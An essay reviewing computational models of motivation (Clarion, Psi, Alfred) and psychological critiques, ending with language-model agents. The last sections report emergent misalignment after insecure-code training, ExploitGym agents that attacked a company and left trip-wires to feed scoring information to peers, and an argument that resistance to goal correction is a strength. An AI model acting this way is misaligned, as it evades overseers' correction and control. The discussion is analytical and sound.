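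The random draw brings back the problem of chatter. If the robot in the original example drew a new goal every ten seconds, it would stick with recharging for only 14 seconds on average. Wilson and colleagues therefore give the current goal a bonus. If the drives stayed constant, a robot with a bonus of 0.4 would fit tyres for about 25 minutes at a time and charge for three and a half. With a bonus of 0.2, it would fit tyres for three and a half minutes and charge for 37 seconds. As with the time lags in the Dynamics of Action, much of the robot's schedule depends on a number added to prevent rapid switching.

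Once Clarion has a goal, another part of the architecture chooses actions. It uses explicit rules that link a situation and a goal to an action, and a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions work. The network needs a reward to learn from, but docking only changes the robot's state. A separate module therefore evaluates whether the new state satisfies the goal, given the active drives, and turns that evaluation into a reward. In most reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the reward. Clarion derives it from drives, but someone still has to program or train the module that does the evaluation.

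As in Read's network, multiplying need by stimulus would leave a starving agent no hungrier than a full one when there is no food about. Wilson and colleagues offer another version of the formula that avoids this, and their example for food is

hunger = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

A starving agent with no food in sight now has a hunger of 0.285, which might be enough to make it search. The achievement example keeps the original form, with a gain of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.10. The slides do not derive these constants from data. A builder could copy them but would have little reason to think they suit a robot.

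### Foragers with a sense of honour

A simulated tribe shows clearly what Clarion's drives do, because the drives compete and the agents' lives depend on the result. *A Cognitive Social Simulation of Tribal Survival Strategies* (Sun and Fleischer, 2012) extended an earlier simulation by Cecconi and Parisi, in which agents gathered food and, in some groups, put part of it into a central store for redistribution. Those agents had very little psychology, but Sun and Fleischer gave theirs drives for food, reproduction and honour.

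The agents lived on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each of which could hold one item of food. Every 40 cycles the program restocked the grid to 2,400 items, or to 3,600 in an easier version and 1,200 in a harsher one. Each item contained 50 units of energy. There were 120 agents at the start and never more than that. An agent began with 60 units, used up one per cycle and died after 350 cycles if it hadn't starved already. It knew where the nearest food was, and could turn, move forward, reproduce, or pick up food.

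When an agent picked up food, it could keep all 50 units or give 20 to the store. Agents with 10 units or fewer might get 5 units a cycle from the store, but no more than a tenth of the population could do so at once. Sun and Fleischer also varied how reliably the group caught and punished agents that gave nothing. An agent with 120 units could have a child if the population was below its limit. It gave the child 60 units and a copy of its internal settings, with a 10 per cent chance of a small mutation.

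To test the drives, they compared eight combinations of gains between 0.5 and 1. Agents generally lived longer when the food drive was strong relative to the others than when it was weak. In the easy world, a weaker honour drive helped them survive. In the harsh world, the gains made little difference, which Sun attributes to agents there having to concentrate on food whatever their gains.

The drive formula shows how this could happen. Suppose food has a gain of 0.5 and honour a gain of 1, with every stimulus at 1 and no baselines. In the harsh world, an agent might have a deficit of 0.9 in food and 0.3 in honour, so its food drive would be stronger, at 0.45 against 0.3. In the easy world, its food deficit might be 0.4 and its honour deficit still 0.3, so its honour drive would be stronger, at 0.3 against 0.2. An observer who saw the agent only in the harsh world could easily conclude that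 it had no sense of honour.

The simulation is good evidence that changing a drive changes what happens to an agent, and that the effect depends on the surroundings. It is less surprising that agents who care more about food live longer. Judging the drives by lifespan also puts honour at a disadvantage, since an honourable agent gives away two-fifths of its food. If Sun and Fleischer had instead measured how many starving agents the store kept alive, honour might have looked better.

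All eight combinations included the same three drives, so comparing them cannot show whether the agents needed drives at all. The obvious comparison is with a program that heads for the nearest food whenever its energy falls below 50 and reproduces whenever it can. It might do well even in the harsh world, where 1,200 items provide 60,000 units of energy after each restocking and 120 agents use only 4,800 before the next. Sun's case for drives is based on environments too unpredictable to program for, and this grid is hardly that unpredictable, since every agent knows where to find food. If the simple program matched Clarion, agents would not need drives to survive on this grid, though drives could still be useful for studying how people weigh honour against hunger.

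### Explaining people who are tired of trying

Many Clarion simulations are instead meant to explain how people behave. Gomez and Sun simulated an experiment in which people watched a video and then took a memory test. Some had to ignore distracting words on the screen. That group scored slightly lower on both versions of the test, at 32.88 against 34.68 on one and 34.87 against 38.32 on the other, but Gomez and Sun report that the differences were not statistically significant.

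In the simulation, a simulated person's achievement drive weakens as they satisfy it. Deliberate thinking takes effort, which is worthwhile only while the drive is strong enough. The simulated people who had ignored the words had a weaker drive by the time of the memory test, so they relied more on automatic responses and remembered less.

This explanation is plausible, but Gomez and Sun set the drive to weaken one and a half times as fast in the group that ignored the words, so they partly built in the difference between the groups. They aimed to reproduce which group did worse, not the actual scores, and a model with a single variable for tiredness could probably do that without any drives.

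*Musings on the utility and challenges of cognitive unification* (Vigo, 2018) reviews Sun's book on Clarion and raises much the same worry as Roberts and Beal, that it is hard to know which parts of a successful model are right. The book leaves the technical details to a later volume, so an expert can't judge whether the models work as Sun describes. Vigo favours mathematical theories over computational ones and warns readers about that bias, but he still thinks Clarion deserves serious attention. His worry about which parts are right is a reason to test the architecture by removing one part at a time. If a simulation of tired people worked as well with the achievement drive fixed at a constant, its success would not count as evidence for that drive.

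### Needs as leaking tanks

Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg spent more than forty years developing Psi, a theory in which living things act to keep certain vital quantities in balance. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, explain it by comparing each need to a leaky storage tank. The tank has a set value, and its current value falls at every step:

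current value = previous value − leak

When a tank's level is below its set value, the agent looks for a way to refill it. Eating produces a pleasure signal that raises the level of the energy tank, and an unpleasant experience produces a displeasure signal that lowers the level of whichever tank it affects.

Differences in leak rates give agents the beginnings of a personality. Suppose one agent's tank for affiliation, the need to belong, leaks 0.002 per step and another's leaks 0.004. If both start full, after 100 steps they are short by 0.2 and 0.4, so the second agent will look for company sooner and more often. Revelle and Condon instead describe an extravert as responding more strongly to the sight of other people. Such an extravert would have nothing to respond to when alone, while a Psi agent's need for company would keep growing.

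Psi includes needs that are not bodily. Certainty is the need for a safe and predictable world, and competence is the need to feel able to cope with whatever comes up. These needs give a well-fed agent a reason to explore or try something difficult, without a separate formula for curiosity.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, turned Dörner's theory into a computer architecture, MicroPsi. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich, in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, describe its needs as physiological, cognitive and social, and object that all of them are hard-wired. In their own model, based on Freud, an agent starts with only bodily needs and develops more complex motives from social rules and memories of what satisfied those needs. Such a robot might learn to seek out the staff because they bring it fresh batteries, whereas a MicroPsi robot with a need for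 affiliation would seek them out even if they never brought it anything. Schaat and colleagues report only preliminary simulations, so it is too early to say which design works better.

### Friends and enemies on one map

Volkmer and Alsabah used Psi to find out whether social behaviour would emerge among agents with needs for affiliation, certainty and competence, as well as for energy and avoiding pain. To choose what to do, an agent first calculates how pressing each need is, by multiplying its shortfall by a weight. The weight is 3 for avoiding pain, 2 for energy and 1 for the rest. An overfull tank counts as no need at all, unlike in Keramati and Gutkin's model, where overshooting a set point is a punishment. The agent then scores each of its plans:

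motive strength = (Σ need × expected satisfaction + urgency) × competence

Urgency rises when an opportunity is nearby, such as food on the next tile. Competence is the average of the level of the agent's competence tank and the agent's estimate of the plan's chance of success. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score, but switches from its current plan only if another scores at least 0.02 higher.

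Suppose an agent is short of energy by 0.3 and of affiliation by 0.4, giving it needs of 0.6 and 0.4. Finding food and chatting to a friend would each satisfy the relevant need by 0.5, so they start with scores of 0.30 and 0.20. But the agent has often failed to find food lately, so it gives that plan a 0.4 chance of success, compared with 1 for the chat. With its competence tank at 0.6, the scores become 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for food and 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the chat. An agent with no plan yet will chat, while one already looking for food will keep looking, because the scores differ by less than 0.02.

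The agents lived on a map of hexagonal tiles where food appeared at random. They remembered where good and bad things had happened to them, and kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent they knew. A friendly act raised the score by 0.1, and an attack lowered it by the same amount. An agent lost far more affiliation by attacking a friend than by attacking an enemy. Volkmer and Alsabah ran three scenarios nine times each, using three sets of agents and three random seeds.

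| Scenario | Typical first score for a member of the other group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One group | None | Early fights, then pairs of close friends |
| Two very hostile groups | −0.9 | More fighting, mostly between groups; more friendships within them |
| Two moderately hostile groups | −0.5 | Less fighting and more friendships across groups |

In the single group, some agents attacked their neighbours at first. Volkmer and Alsabah had made successful attacks the greatest source of competence, so an agent whose other needs were met had reason to attack. Attackers soon lost affiliation and got hurt, and the agents turned to healing each other. Most then settled into pairs that swapped information about the map and stopped only to eat. Occasionally a third agent tried to join a pair, was repeatedly rejected, and attacked. Volkmer and Alsabah interpret this as a mixture of frustration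 and envy.

Nobody had written a rule for forming pairs or taking revenge, so the needs did produce behaviour that was not in any one plan. But the plans were hard-coded, and Volkmer and Alsabah set several parameters by trial and error. The hostility between groups was also present from the start, in the low scores that agents gave to strangers from the other group. In four of the nine runs with very hostile groups, some agents still made friends with members of the other group, usually when a lonely agent met an enemy and nobody else was around.

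Volkmer and Alsabah wanted to know whether an enemy makes a group more cohesive. Friendships within groups did increase when there was a second group, but Volkmer and Alsabah attribute this to agents moving around more to find food and avoid enemies, which split up pairs and brought agents into contact with more of their own side. Competition for food might therefore have had the same effect without any hostility. Comparison with the single group shows the effect of adding another group, but it doesn't separate the effect of hostility from that of crowding. That would take a fourth scenario with a second group that the agents had no reason to dislike.

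None of the scenarios included simpler agents without needs for comparison. If such an agent attacked anyone with a low score and talked to anyone with a high one, it would also fight mostly with the other group. But it might not form pairs that broke up at mealtimes, or make friends with an enemy out of loneliness. Running these simpler agents on the same map would show which patterns depend on the needs.

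Volkmer and Alsabah's agents exchanged information about places much more often than information about each other, although both kinds of exchange satisfied their needs about equally. The researchers had all the agents' equations but couldn't explain this preference, which was one of the agents' strongest. A formal theory of motivation lets its user compute what an agent will do, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand why.

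### A butler on a desert island

The most direct attempt to test motivation by removing it used Alfred, a simulated household robot. In *The Source of Desire*, Addison (2022) proposed giving such an agent an identity made up of roles, values, beliefs and attitudes, but explicitly did not claim it would improve on existing methods. In *la VIDA*, Addison then built a version of the agent and compared it with one that had no motivation system.

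In the story behind the test, Alfred loses its family on a sea voyage and ends up on a deserted island. Its battery works, but there are no floors to vacuum and nobody to give it orders. Addison wanted it to choose goals that were useful and suited its character. Alfred therefore has scores for the Big Five traits and ten basic values, needs for autonomy, achievement, power and affiliation, and drives such as maintaining order. It ranks possible goals partly by how well they fit this profile. The design follows the psychologist Julius Kuhl's PSI theory, which shares an abbreviation with Dörner's tank model but is unrelated to it.

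In Kuhl's theory, moods help to switch a person between planning and acting. Alfred therefore needs a negative mood to plan and a positive one to act, and if it is in the wrong mood, it can meditate or walk on the beach to change it. This may be a fair model of people, but having to change mood first delays a robot's work, so the design needs to bring some benefit that justifies the delay.

Addison ran each version 100 times, with up to seven goals per run, and added up the utility of the goals it achieved. The version with motives did better overall. But it ran on the island, where it could choose from six goals, while the version without motives ran in the family home with only three.

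| Goal | Utility | Home, without motives | Island, with motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | | ✓ |
| Farm | 16 | | ✓ |
| Maintain itself | 13 | ✓ | ✓ |
| Clean | 10 | ✓ | ✓ |
| Explore | 6 | | ✓ |
| Recharge | 4 | ✓ | ✓ |

The goals available at home have an average utility of 9, and those on the island average 11. A robot that chose at random and always succeeded would therefore do better on the island, even without motives. One that always chose the most useful goal would get a utility of 17 each time on the island and 13 at home. The starting conditions also differed. For example, Alfred's battery started at 60 in the house and 30 on the island. Because the experiment changed the robot's motives, surroundings and options together, nobody can tell which change caused the difference in results.

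Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and suggests that they could be due to the randomly generated starting values. Repeating the test with many sets of values, as Addison proposes, would help with that problem but not with the difference between house and island. Alfred's internal measures don't settle the matter either. Its total reward rose throughout, but it could not have fallen because the program contained no negative rewards, and the version without motives had no comparable measures of well-being or frustration.

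On the island, Alfred chose among six goals. Addison had written all of them, along with the plans for achieving them, and Alfred's motives affected only the order in which it chose them. Like Luck and d'Inverno's agents, Alfred selected from goals it had been given and did not invent a new one.

A fair test would put both versions on the island with the same goals and battery charge, along with a third version that ranked goals by utility alone. The third version would be hard to beat, because the score is utility and the motivated robot gives up some of it for goals that suit its character. Motives could make up for this only if they led the robot to fail less often, as Addison expected. They might still be worth having if they kept a robot's conduct appropriate when nobody was there to guide it, which Addison also wanted. That could be tested by counting how often each version did something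 its family would have forbidden.

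## Are the psychological accounts precise enough to program from?

Psychologists have long explained people's behavior using needs like Alfred's for achievement, power, affiliation and autonomy. But a programmer can't work out from the name "achievement" alone what should raise the need, what should satisfy it or what the robot should do about it.

In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) argue that theories of complex human motives usually name a cause of behaviour without explaining how it works. They see this as a fault in the psychology as well as a difficulty for programmers.

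### A need with nothing inside it

The main example is the need for competence, one of the three basic needs in self-determination theory. This is the need to experience mastery and success. Psychologists use it to explain why monkeys work at puzzles, why people explore without reward and why they keep learning about a subject for years. Hunger can't explain any of this, so the theory holds that we have a basic motivation to master our surroundings.

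Murayama and Jach accept that such a need is useful because it lets psychologists predict kinds of behaviour they have not yet observed, so the explanation is not merely circular. But they object that naming the need doesn't explain what it is or how it produces an action, which they call the black-box problem. It is like explaining a man's behaviour by a smaller man inside him, since we would then have to ask what moves the smaller man. Hull could tie hunger to a lack of food in the body, but complex motives don't appear to have such a simple physical basis.

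It is also hard to measure the effect of something nobody has defined. Suppose psychologists find that students whose need for competence is satisfied score 10 points higher in maths, but that the difference falls to 4 points among students with equal self-esteem. If self-esteem is a separate influence, 4 is the better estimate. If feeling good about yourself is part of having the need satisfied, comparing only students with equal self-esteem removes some of the effect, and the answer may be 10. More data won't settle this, because statistical tests can show that two questionnaires measure different things, but not what those things are.

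Murayama and Jach propose that a motive describes patterns in behaviour and experience, and that the processes behind those patterns need not contain the motive. They illustrate such processes with multiplication. Two people may both work out that 7 × 48 is 336, one by adding up seven 48s and the other by adding 280 and 56. "Can multiply" describes both of them, but only the first should take much longer over 9 × 48 than over 3 × 48, so timing people could show which method they use.

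In one model of the need for competence, an agent notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill, and looks for the information if it seems worth having. Finding it is rewarding, so the agent comes to value similar information more. The agent also notices more gaps as its knowledge grows. An agent built like this would seem to have a need for competence, though no part of it represents one. The model also separates two behaviours attributed to the same need. People explore because information is rewarding, but they stay interested for years because each answer leads to new questions.

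### From words to a program

Murayama and Jach present the model in words and a diagram, so a programmer would have to finish it. Suppose the tyre robot keeps a list of yes-or-no questions about wheel nuts, such as whether a new type tightens clockwise, and can settle each one with a test. Let *p* be the probability it gives to "yes", and *w* how much it values answers about wheel nuts. One possible program is this:

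| In words | In the program | What the programmer had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent notices a gap in its knowledge. | *g* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) | How to measure a gap |
| It looks for the answer if that seems worthwhile. | *v* = *wg*; run the test if *v* > 0.3 | The threshold |
| Finding the answer makes it value similar answers more. | *w* becomes *w* + 0.2(*g* − *w*) | The learning rate, and which answers are similar |
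| Knowing more makes it notice further gaps. | Add *m* new questions to the list | *m* |

The program produces something like a growing interest. If *w* starts at 0.5, a question with even odds has a gap of 1 bit and a value of 0.5, so the robot runs the test. A question that the robot is already 90 per cent sure about has a gap of 0.47 bits and a value of only 0.23, so the robot ignores it. After two tests on even-odds questions, *w* has risen to 0.68. This raises the value of the ignored question to 0.32, and the robot investigates it.

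Whether the robot's interest lasts depends on *m*, the average number of new questions each answer raises. Suppose the robot starts with ten questions worth testing. If *m* is 0.8, the list shrinks by an average of 0.2 questions per test, and the robot runs out and goes back to work after about 50 tests. If *m* is 1.2, the list grows to about 20 questions after 50 tests, and the robot may never go back to fitting tyres. "The more we know, the more gaps we notice" describes both cases, so it doesn't tell a programmer which value of *m* to use.

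The robot's behavior also depends on how the programmer measures a gap. The formula in the table is entropy, which is highest when the two answers are equally likely. Every toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so a robot with this measure would keep watching coin tosses, as Schmidhuber's early agents would have kept watching random dots. If the programmer instead used novelty, or how much the answer changes the robot's beliefs, the robot would soon stop watching. Murayama and Jach mention all three measures and leave the choice to further research.

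### Smaller boxes

One objection in the twenty-five commentaries published with the article is that the model replaces one black box with several smaller ones. For example, nothing in the wheel-nut program explains why the robot acts whenever an answer is valuable enough. Murayama and Jach concede that their model implicitly assumes a motivation to seek rewarding information, and that nobody can eliminate such assumptions without fully understanding the biology. They reply that the assumptions at least become narrower. Few people would say that we had a motive to look when we look at something that suddenly appears.

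That seems a good reply, and a programmer can stop explaining sooner than a psychologist can. A computer will execute "run the test if *v* > 0.3" without anyone explaining why, so the smaller boxes are a problem for a program only if nobody has specified their inputs and outputs.

Several commentators, including Heckhausen and Rheinberg, replied that psychology already has theories of the mechanisms, and cited Atkinson's equation for how strongly a task attracts a person. Murayama and Jach answered that an equation can be exact and still leave out the process. Atkinson's takes a person's estimated chance of success as given, so a programmer would have to decide how someone who has missed three throws out of four arrives at an estimate for the fifth. Vassena and Gottlieb gave a similar example. An established theory predicts people's effort from a task's difficulty and importance, but when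 Vassena and three other researchers built a computational model of this, the agent also needed a way to adjust how it learned about difficulty, especially if conditions kept changing.

Another complaint about such theories is that they don't describe change over time. This is true of Atkinson's 1957 equation, but his later work with Birch is almost entirely about such change. Even there, a programmer has to supply the forces that make each tendency grow.

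Scarantino, and separately Sheldon and Ryan, object that motives must be causes, because changing people's motives changes what they do. Murayama and Jach reply that experimenters rarely change a motive directly. If teachers give pupils more choice and the pupils work harder, we know that the teachers' behaviour had an effect, but not whether it worked through a need for autonomy. They agree with another commentator, Jurjako, that motives are like the equator, which is useful for navigation although there is no line on the ground.

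The builder of an artificial agent decides whether a motive is a cause of its behavior. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents have a competence tank whose level affects the score of every plan, so changing that level changes what the agents do. The wheel-nut robot has no such number. An observer might find both equally eager to master their surroundings, but their owners would have to adjust them differently. To make the wheel-nut robot more eager, its owner could lower the threshold, which would make it test more trivial questions, or raise *m*, which would make it continue the tests for longer.

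Wurm, van der Ham and Schomaker warned that a program can reproduce behaviour without explaining how people produce it. Models that calculate the values of options fitted brain-scan data, so many researchers concluded that particular brain regions calculate those values. More recent work suggests that models that adjust actions directly may fit better. The commentators acknowledge that an engineer can use either kind. But if a robot behaves like a person, that is only weak evidence that people work the same way, and anyone who used the resemblance to predict what the robot would do in a new situation could be badly wrong.

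### Which needs should go in?

A programmer who wants to build in needs directly has to choose a list of them. Henry Murray, in *Explorations in Personality* (1938), named about twenty psychological needs besides bodily ones. Steven Reiss later derived sixteen basic desires from questionnaires, and self-determination theory has three basic psychological needs. Psi and Clarion, which already run as programs, have their own lists.

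| | Murray | Reiss | Self-determination theory | Psi | Clarion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Affiliation | Social contact | Relatedness | Affiliation | Affiliation |
| Mastery | Achievement | Nearest is power | Competence | Competence | Achievement |
| Independence | Autonomy | Independence | Autonomy | None | Autonomy |
| Knowledge | Understanding | Curiosity | None of its own | Nearest is certainty | Curiosity |

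The lists agree most closely on the need for company. They differ on independence, and the choice of list affects how a robot takes orders. If the foreman tells it to do something it was about to do anyway, the order frustrates a robot that needs autonomy but not a Psi robot, which has no such need. The entries for knowledge can also lead to different behaviour. If an unfamiliar machine appears in the factory, a robot with a drive for curiosity would go and look at it. A robot that needs certainty could do that too, or it could retreat to the aisles it knows, where its surroundings are predictable.

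Even if two lists of needs cover the same motives, the number of needs can change what an agent does. Suppose a robot's need to recharge has a strength of 0.6, and practising on an unfamiliar wheel would serve a need for mastery with a strength of 0.4. The robot recharges. Another programmer splits mastery into achievement and curiosity and gives each a strength of 0.4. If the program adds up the support for each goal, as Clarion does, practising now has a strength of 0.8 and the robot practises instead of recharging, though the programmer didn't intend that change. Psychologists have worried since the 1920s about giving one thing two names, and a program that sums needs would count that thing twice.

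Combining different needs into one also causes problems. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, recommends a taxonomy with five broad clusters of human motives, in which relatedness includes both making friends and dominance. If a programmer represented that whole cluster with one of Psi's tanks, the agent could satisfy its need for friendship by dominating others.

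Murayama and Jach note that those who compiled the early lists of needs could never be sure whether two similar needs were distinct. A programmer could test a list by merging two needs and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. This would show whether the distinction matters in that program, but not whether people have one need or two.

### Goals that grow out of conflict

A list of needs also doesn't explain how anyone comes to want a doctorate. In 2025 Muraven proposed that complex goals grow out of conflicts between simple ones. A baby wants to be close to its caregiver and to explore. It can't explore while it is being held, but once it is on the floor it wants to be picked up again. Then it discovers that a smile from across the room is nearly as good as being held, so it can explore and feel safe at once. Getting smiles becomes a goal in its own right, and over the years further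 conflicts lead to more abstract goals, such as good marks and the approval of society.

Atkinson and Birch treated this kind of switching back and forth as a fault and added time lags to stop it. Muraven proposes that it causes goals to develop. His proposal is attractive because, unlike Luck and d'Inverno's agent, an agent built on it would not need a store of ready-made goals. The tyre robot, switching between fitting tyres and keeping charged, might learn to work in the bay next to the charger, and being in that bay could become a new goal. To implement this, a programmer would have to quantify at least three parts of the verbal account.

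The first is the amount of conflict. Suppose the robot's need to fit tyres is at 0.9 and its need to charge is at 0.1, and later both are at 0.5. If conflict is the sum of the needs, it is the same at both moments. If it is their product, it is much higher at the second, at 0.25 against 0.09. If it is the number of times the robot has changed its mind in the past hour, the needs at any one moment don't determine it. Psychologists can't tell the programmer which to use. Lucas (2025), in *Towards a Coherent Understanding of Goal Conflict*, finds that research on employees' conflicting goals has no shared understanding of what goal conflict is, and that the concept has become a black box. *Aiming at a Moving Target* describes two views of conflict, as a relation between goals and as something that happens while people pursue them, and recommends combining them. That would make the quantity harder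 to define, because whether two goals conflict would then depend partly on how well the agent can foresee what each will require.

The programmer also has to decide how the agent finds candidates for a new goal. Muraven suggests random search, copying others and direct instruction. Random search is slow. A robot with 20 basic movements would take just over a year to try all 3.2 million sequences of five, at ten seconds each. Copying and instruction are much faster, but much of the new goal then comes from whoever the robot copied or obeyed, so the robot generates less of it than the theory seemed to imply.

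Finally, the program needs a rule for when a new goal counts as lasting. The foreman could give the robot a battery that runs for a week and see whether it still prefers the bay next to the charger. If it doesn't, the bay was only a means of staying charged. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, offer a quantity that might help. In their model, commitment to a goal gains momentum as progress brings rewards, and the momentum keeps the agent committed when circumstances change. This persistence made people do worse in the experiment, but Aenugu and O'Doherty show that it can be an advantage in more realistic conditions. A programmer could count a goal as lasting once its momentum passed some level, but would still have to pick the level.

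The nearest formal theories are exact enough to compare with data, but they address a different question: how people divide their effort among goals they already have. In *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, Ballard, Vancouver and Neal compared four computational models with people's choices in four experiments. *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making* combines six theoretical perspectives in one quantitative framework, in which motivation depends on the distance to the goal, the time left and the rate of progress required. Muraven himself asked in 2017 for more complete models of goal conflict and more formal models of how people switch between goals.

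### Would competing goals be safer?

The missing rules also affect Muraven's case for building such agents. Muraven argues that an agent with many independent goals is safer than an agent with one, because a badly specified goal would have less influence. The size of that reduction depends on how the agent chooses between its goals. Suppose an agent has five goals that should each have a strength of 0.5, and a mistake sets one of them to 5. If the agent divides its time in proportion to strength, it spends 71 per cent of its time on the faulty goal instead of 20 per cent. If it always pursues the strongest goal, it spends all its time on the faulty one. To prevent this, Muraven would have the agent tire of suppressing its other goals, so that it eventually switches. That could work if the programmer makes the agent tire soon enough.

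Muraven also expects that trying to change or remove a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail, and he presents this resistance to change as a strength. It would protect the agent from tampering, but would also prevent its owners from correcting a goal that turned out badly. They couldn't rely on tests of other agents to find the fault in advance either, since he thinks each trained system may need its own verification.

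### How much would formal theory help?

Psychologists who want more formal theory see gaps like these as a reason to write theories as models from the start. Donald Robinaugh and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers*, argue that people can't reliably work out in their heads what a theory with many interacting parts implies. Guest and Martin made a similar point with their pizza example. Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2021), in *Theory Construction Methodology*, recommend that psychologists first establish a phenomenon, then draft an explanation in words, turn it into a formal model, and check whether the model produces the phenomenon before judging the theory as a whole.

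The check shows that the wheel-nut program produces an interest that lasts for years only if each answer raises about one new question or more. Murayama and Jach's verbal version doesn't mention this condition, which psychologists could test by counting the questions students ask as they learn more about a subject.

But formalising a theory doesn't guarantee that it explains anything. Murayama and Jach point out that a modeller can make an agent explore by adding a bonus for exploring to its utility function, but the resulting equation explains no more than the phrase "need for competence". They think a good verbal account of a process can be better than that, and that a mathematical form is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation. Clarion's bonus for the current goal has the same weakness as an explanation of why people persist, although it is a good way to stop a robot from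 switching back and forth between goals.

An accurate model can also be too complicated for its intended users. Schuetze and Rutten noted in their commentary that two leading education researchers, Carroll in 1963 and Bloom in 1976, produced process models of school learning that got little attention because they were so complex. Murayama and Jach partly agree, but add that doctors save lives with drugs whose mechanisms nobody understands, and could probably save more if they understood the mechanisms.

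Psychologists are also trying to describe people, and an accurate description of people may not suit a robot's job. If they found that each answer raises 1.1 new questions for the average student, that would be a real discovery about curiosity. But it would be a poor setting for a robot that fits tyres, because the robot would have more and more questions to pursue instead of doing its work.

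## Do language-model agents show that no such theory is needed?

Developers now build agents that write software, search the web and work for days at a time, without first deciding whether curiosity is a need or how fast that need should grow. Each agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text. Other software gives the model a memory and tools, such as a search engine, and feeds back the results of its actions. If these agents work well without a theory of motivation, they seem to refute the claim that developers need one.

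Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* where these agents get their dispositions. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue such stories well, the model has to represent what each character wants and believes, so it learns to imitate a great many characters. In post-training, developers give it conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. A persona is the character that a language model displays in a conversation or task, and the Assistant is the persona that most users meet.

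None of these steps requires a list of motives. Developers may describe the character they want, but they can do so in ordinary words. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the online textbook RLHF Book, describes the "constitution" used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is a plain-text list of principles, such as truthfulness, that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers and to produce data for further training. According to the lecture, the constitution is an input to training and does not describe how the finished model will behave.

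The finished model can surprise its developers. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. They explain this by asking what sort of person would give the replies used in training. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the requests used in training explicitly ask for insecure code, the same replies don't have this effect, because a helpful person might write them too.

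This explanation is a theory of personality, though a verbal one. A developer can use it to predict which way a batch of training examples will probably push the Assistant's character, but not how far. Language models therefore show that people can build a capable agent without a theory of its motives, but not that they can predict what the agent will be like without one.

### Days of work without supervision

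In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the agents went on to attack a company, and OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that many of the agents ran for several days. These agents were therefore autonomous in the weak sense that they kept working for days without further instructions. The length of a run doesn't measure an agent's ability, because it depended partly on the computing budget OpenAI gave each agent, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

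Whether they were also autonomous in the strong sense depends on where their goals came from. OpenAI gave them the goal of retrieving the flag, and most of what they did served that goal or the closely related goal of getting a passing score. An agent that looks for a password to get a flag is forming a subgoal, like a driverless taxi choosing a route.

Some of their behaviour is harder to explain this way. The agents wanted to know how their work would be scored, but they shut down after submitting it. One agent realised that it could leave behind a small program, which METR calls a trip-wire, to send the other agents information about the scoring process. A faulty trip-wire could ruin an agent's own submission, and a successful one would help that agent very little, since the agent would no longer be running. Several agents set one up anyway, and one reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that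 doing so would be altruistic.

According to METR, the agents have a general inclination to help their peers. If that inclination lasts and gives rise to goals, it is a motive in the same sense as the tyre robot's hunger. But many of the agents that volunteered were near the end of their budgets or believed that the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. They may also have treated passing the test as a shared goal. Better evidence of strong autonomy would come from an agent that had a solvable task and plenty of time, but stopped to help a stranger with something unrelated.

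A developer who wants an agent to generate goals more systematically can also add a motivational component to the language model. The options include:

- needs that grow over time and shrink when the agent acts on them, as in the simulated people that Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, based on Maslow's hierarchy of needs
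- a component that monitors progress and adjusts the agent's goals, which Hu and Ying (2025), in *Unified Mind Model*, chose because human-like motivation was too complex to build
- a contract under which the agent earns or loses computing power and permissions according to its verified results, as Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes.

### Motivation on a scale from 0 to 100

Training might have produced something like motivation without anyone planning it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for it by asking five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks in 15 categories. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral.

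Programming tasks tended to get high ratings, while tedious tasks such as counting from 1 to a billion got low ones. The category of a task accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in its ratings. When Nahum and colleagues asked the same questions again, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. Ratings typically changed by about 5 points, except for Llama's, which changed by 16.

This consistency is weaker evidence than it would be in people. Someone who gives a task the same rating on two different days has slept, eaten and done other things in between. A language model starts each session with the same weights, so we should expect it to answer the same question in much the same way. Nothing builds up between sessions, so the rating does not behave like a drive. To test for something like Atkinson and Birch's tendencies, researchers could have a model write fifty summaries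 in one session and see whether its motivation to write another falls.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to break their motivation down into interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. A factor analysis grouped the first three into a "want" factor and the other two into an "able" factor. The two factors correlated at 0.66, so the models' ratings did not distinguish very clearly between wanting to do a task and being able to do it.

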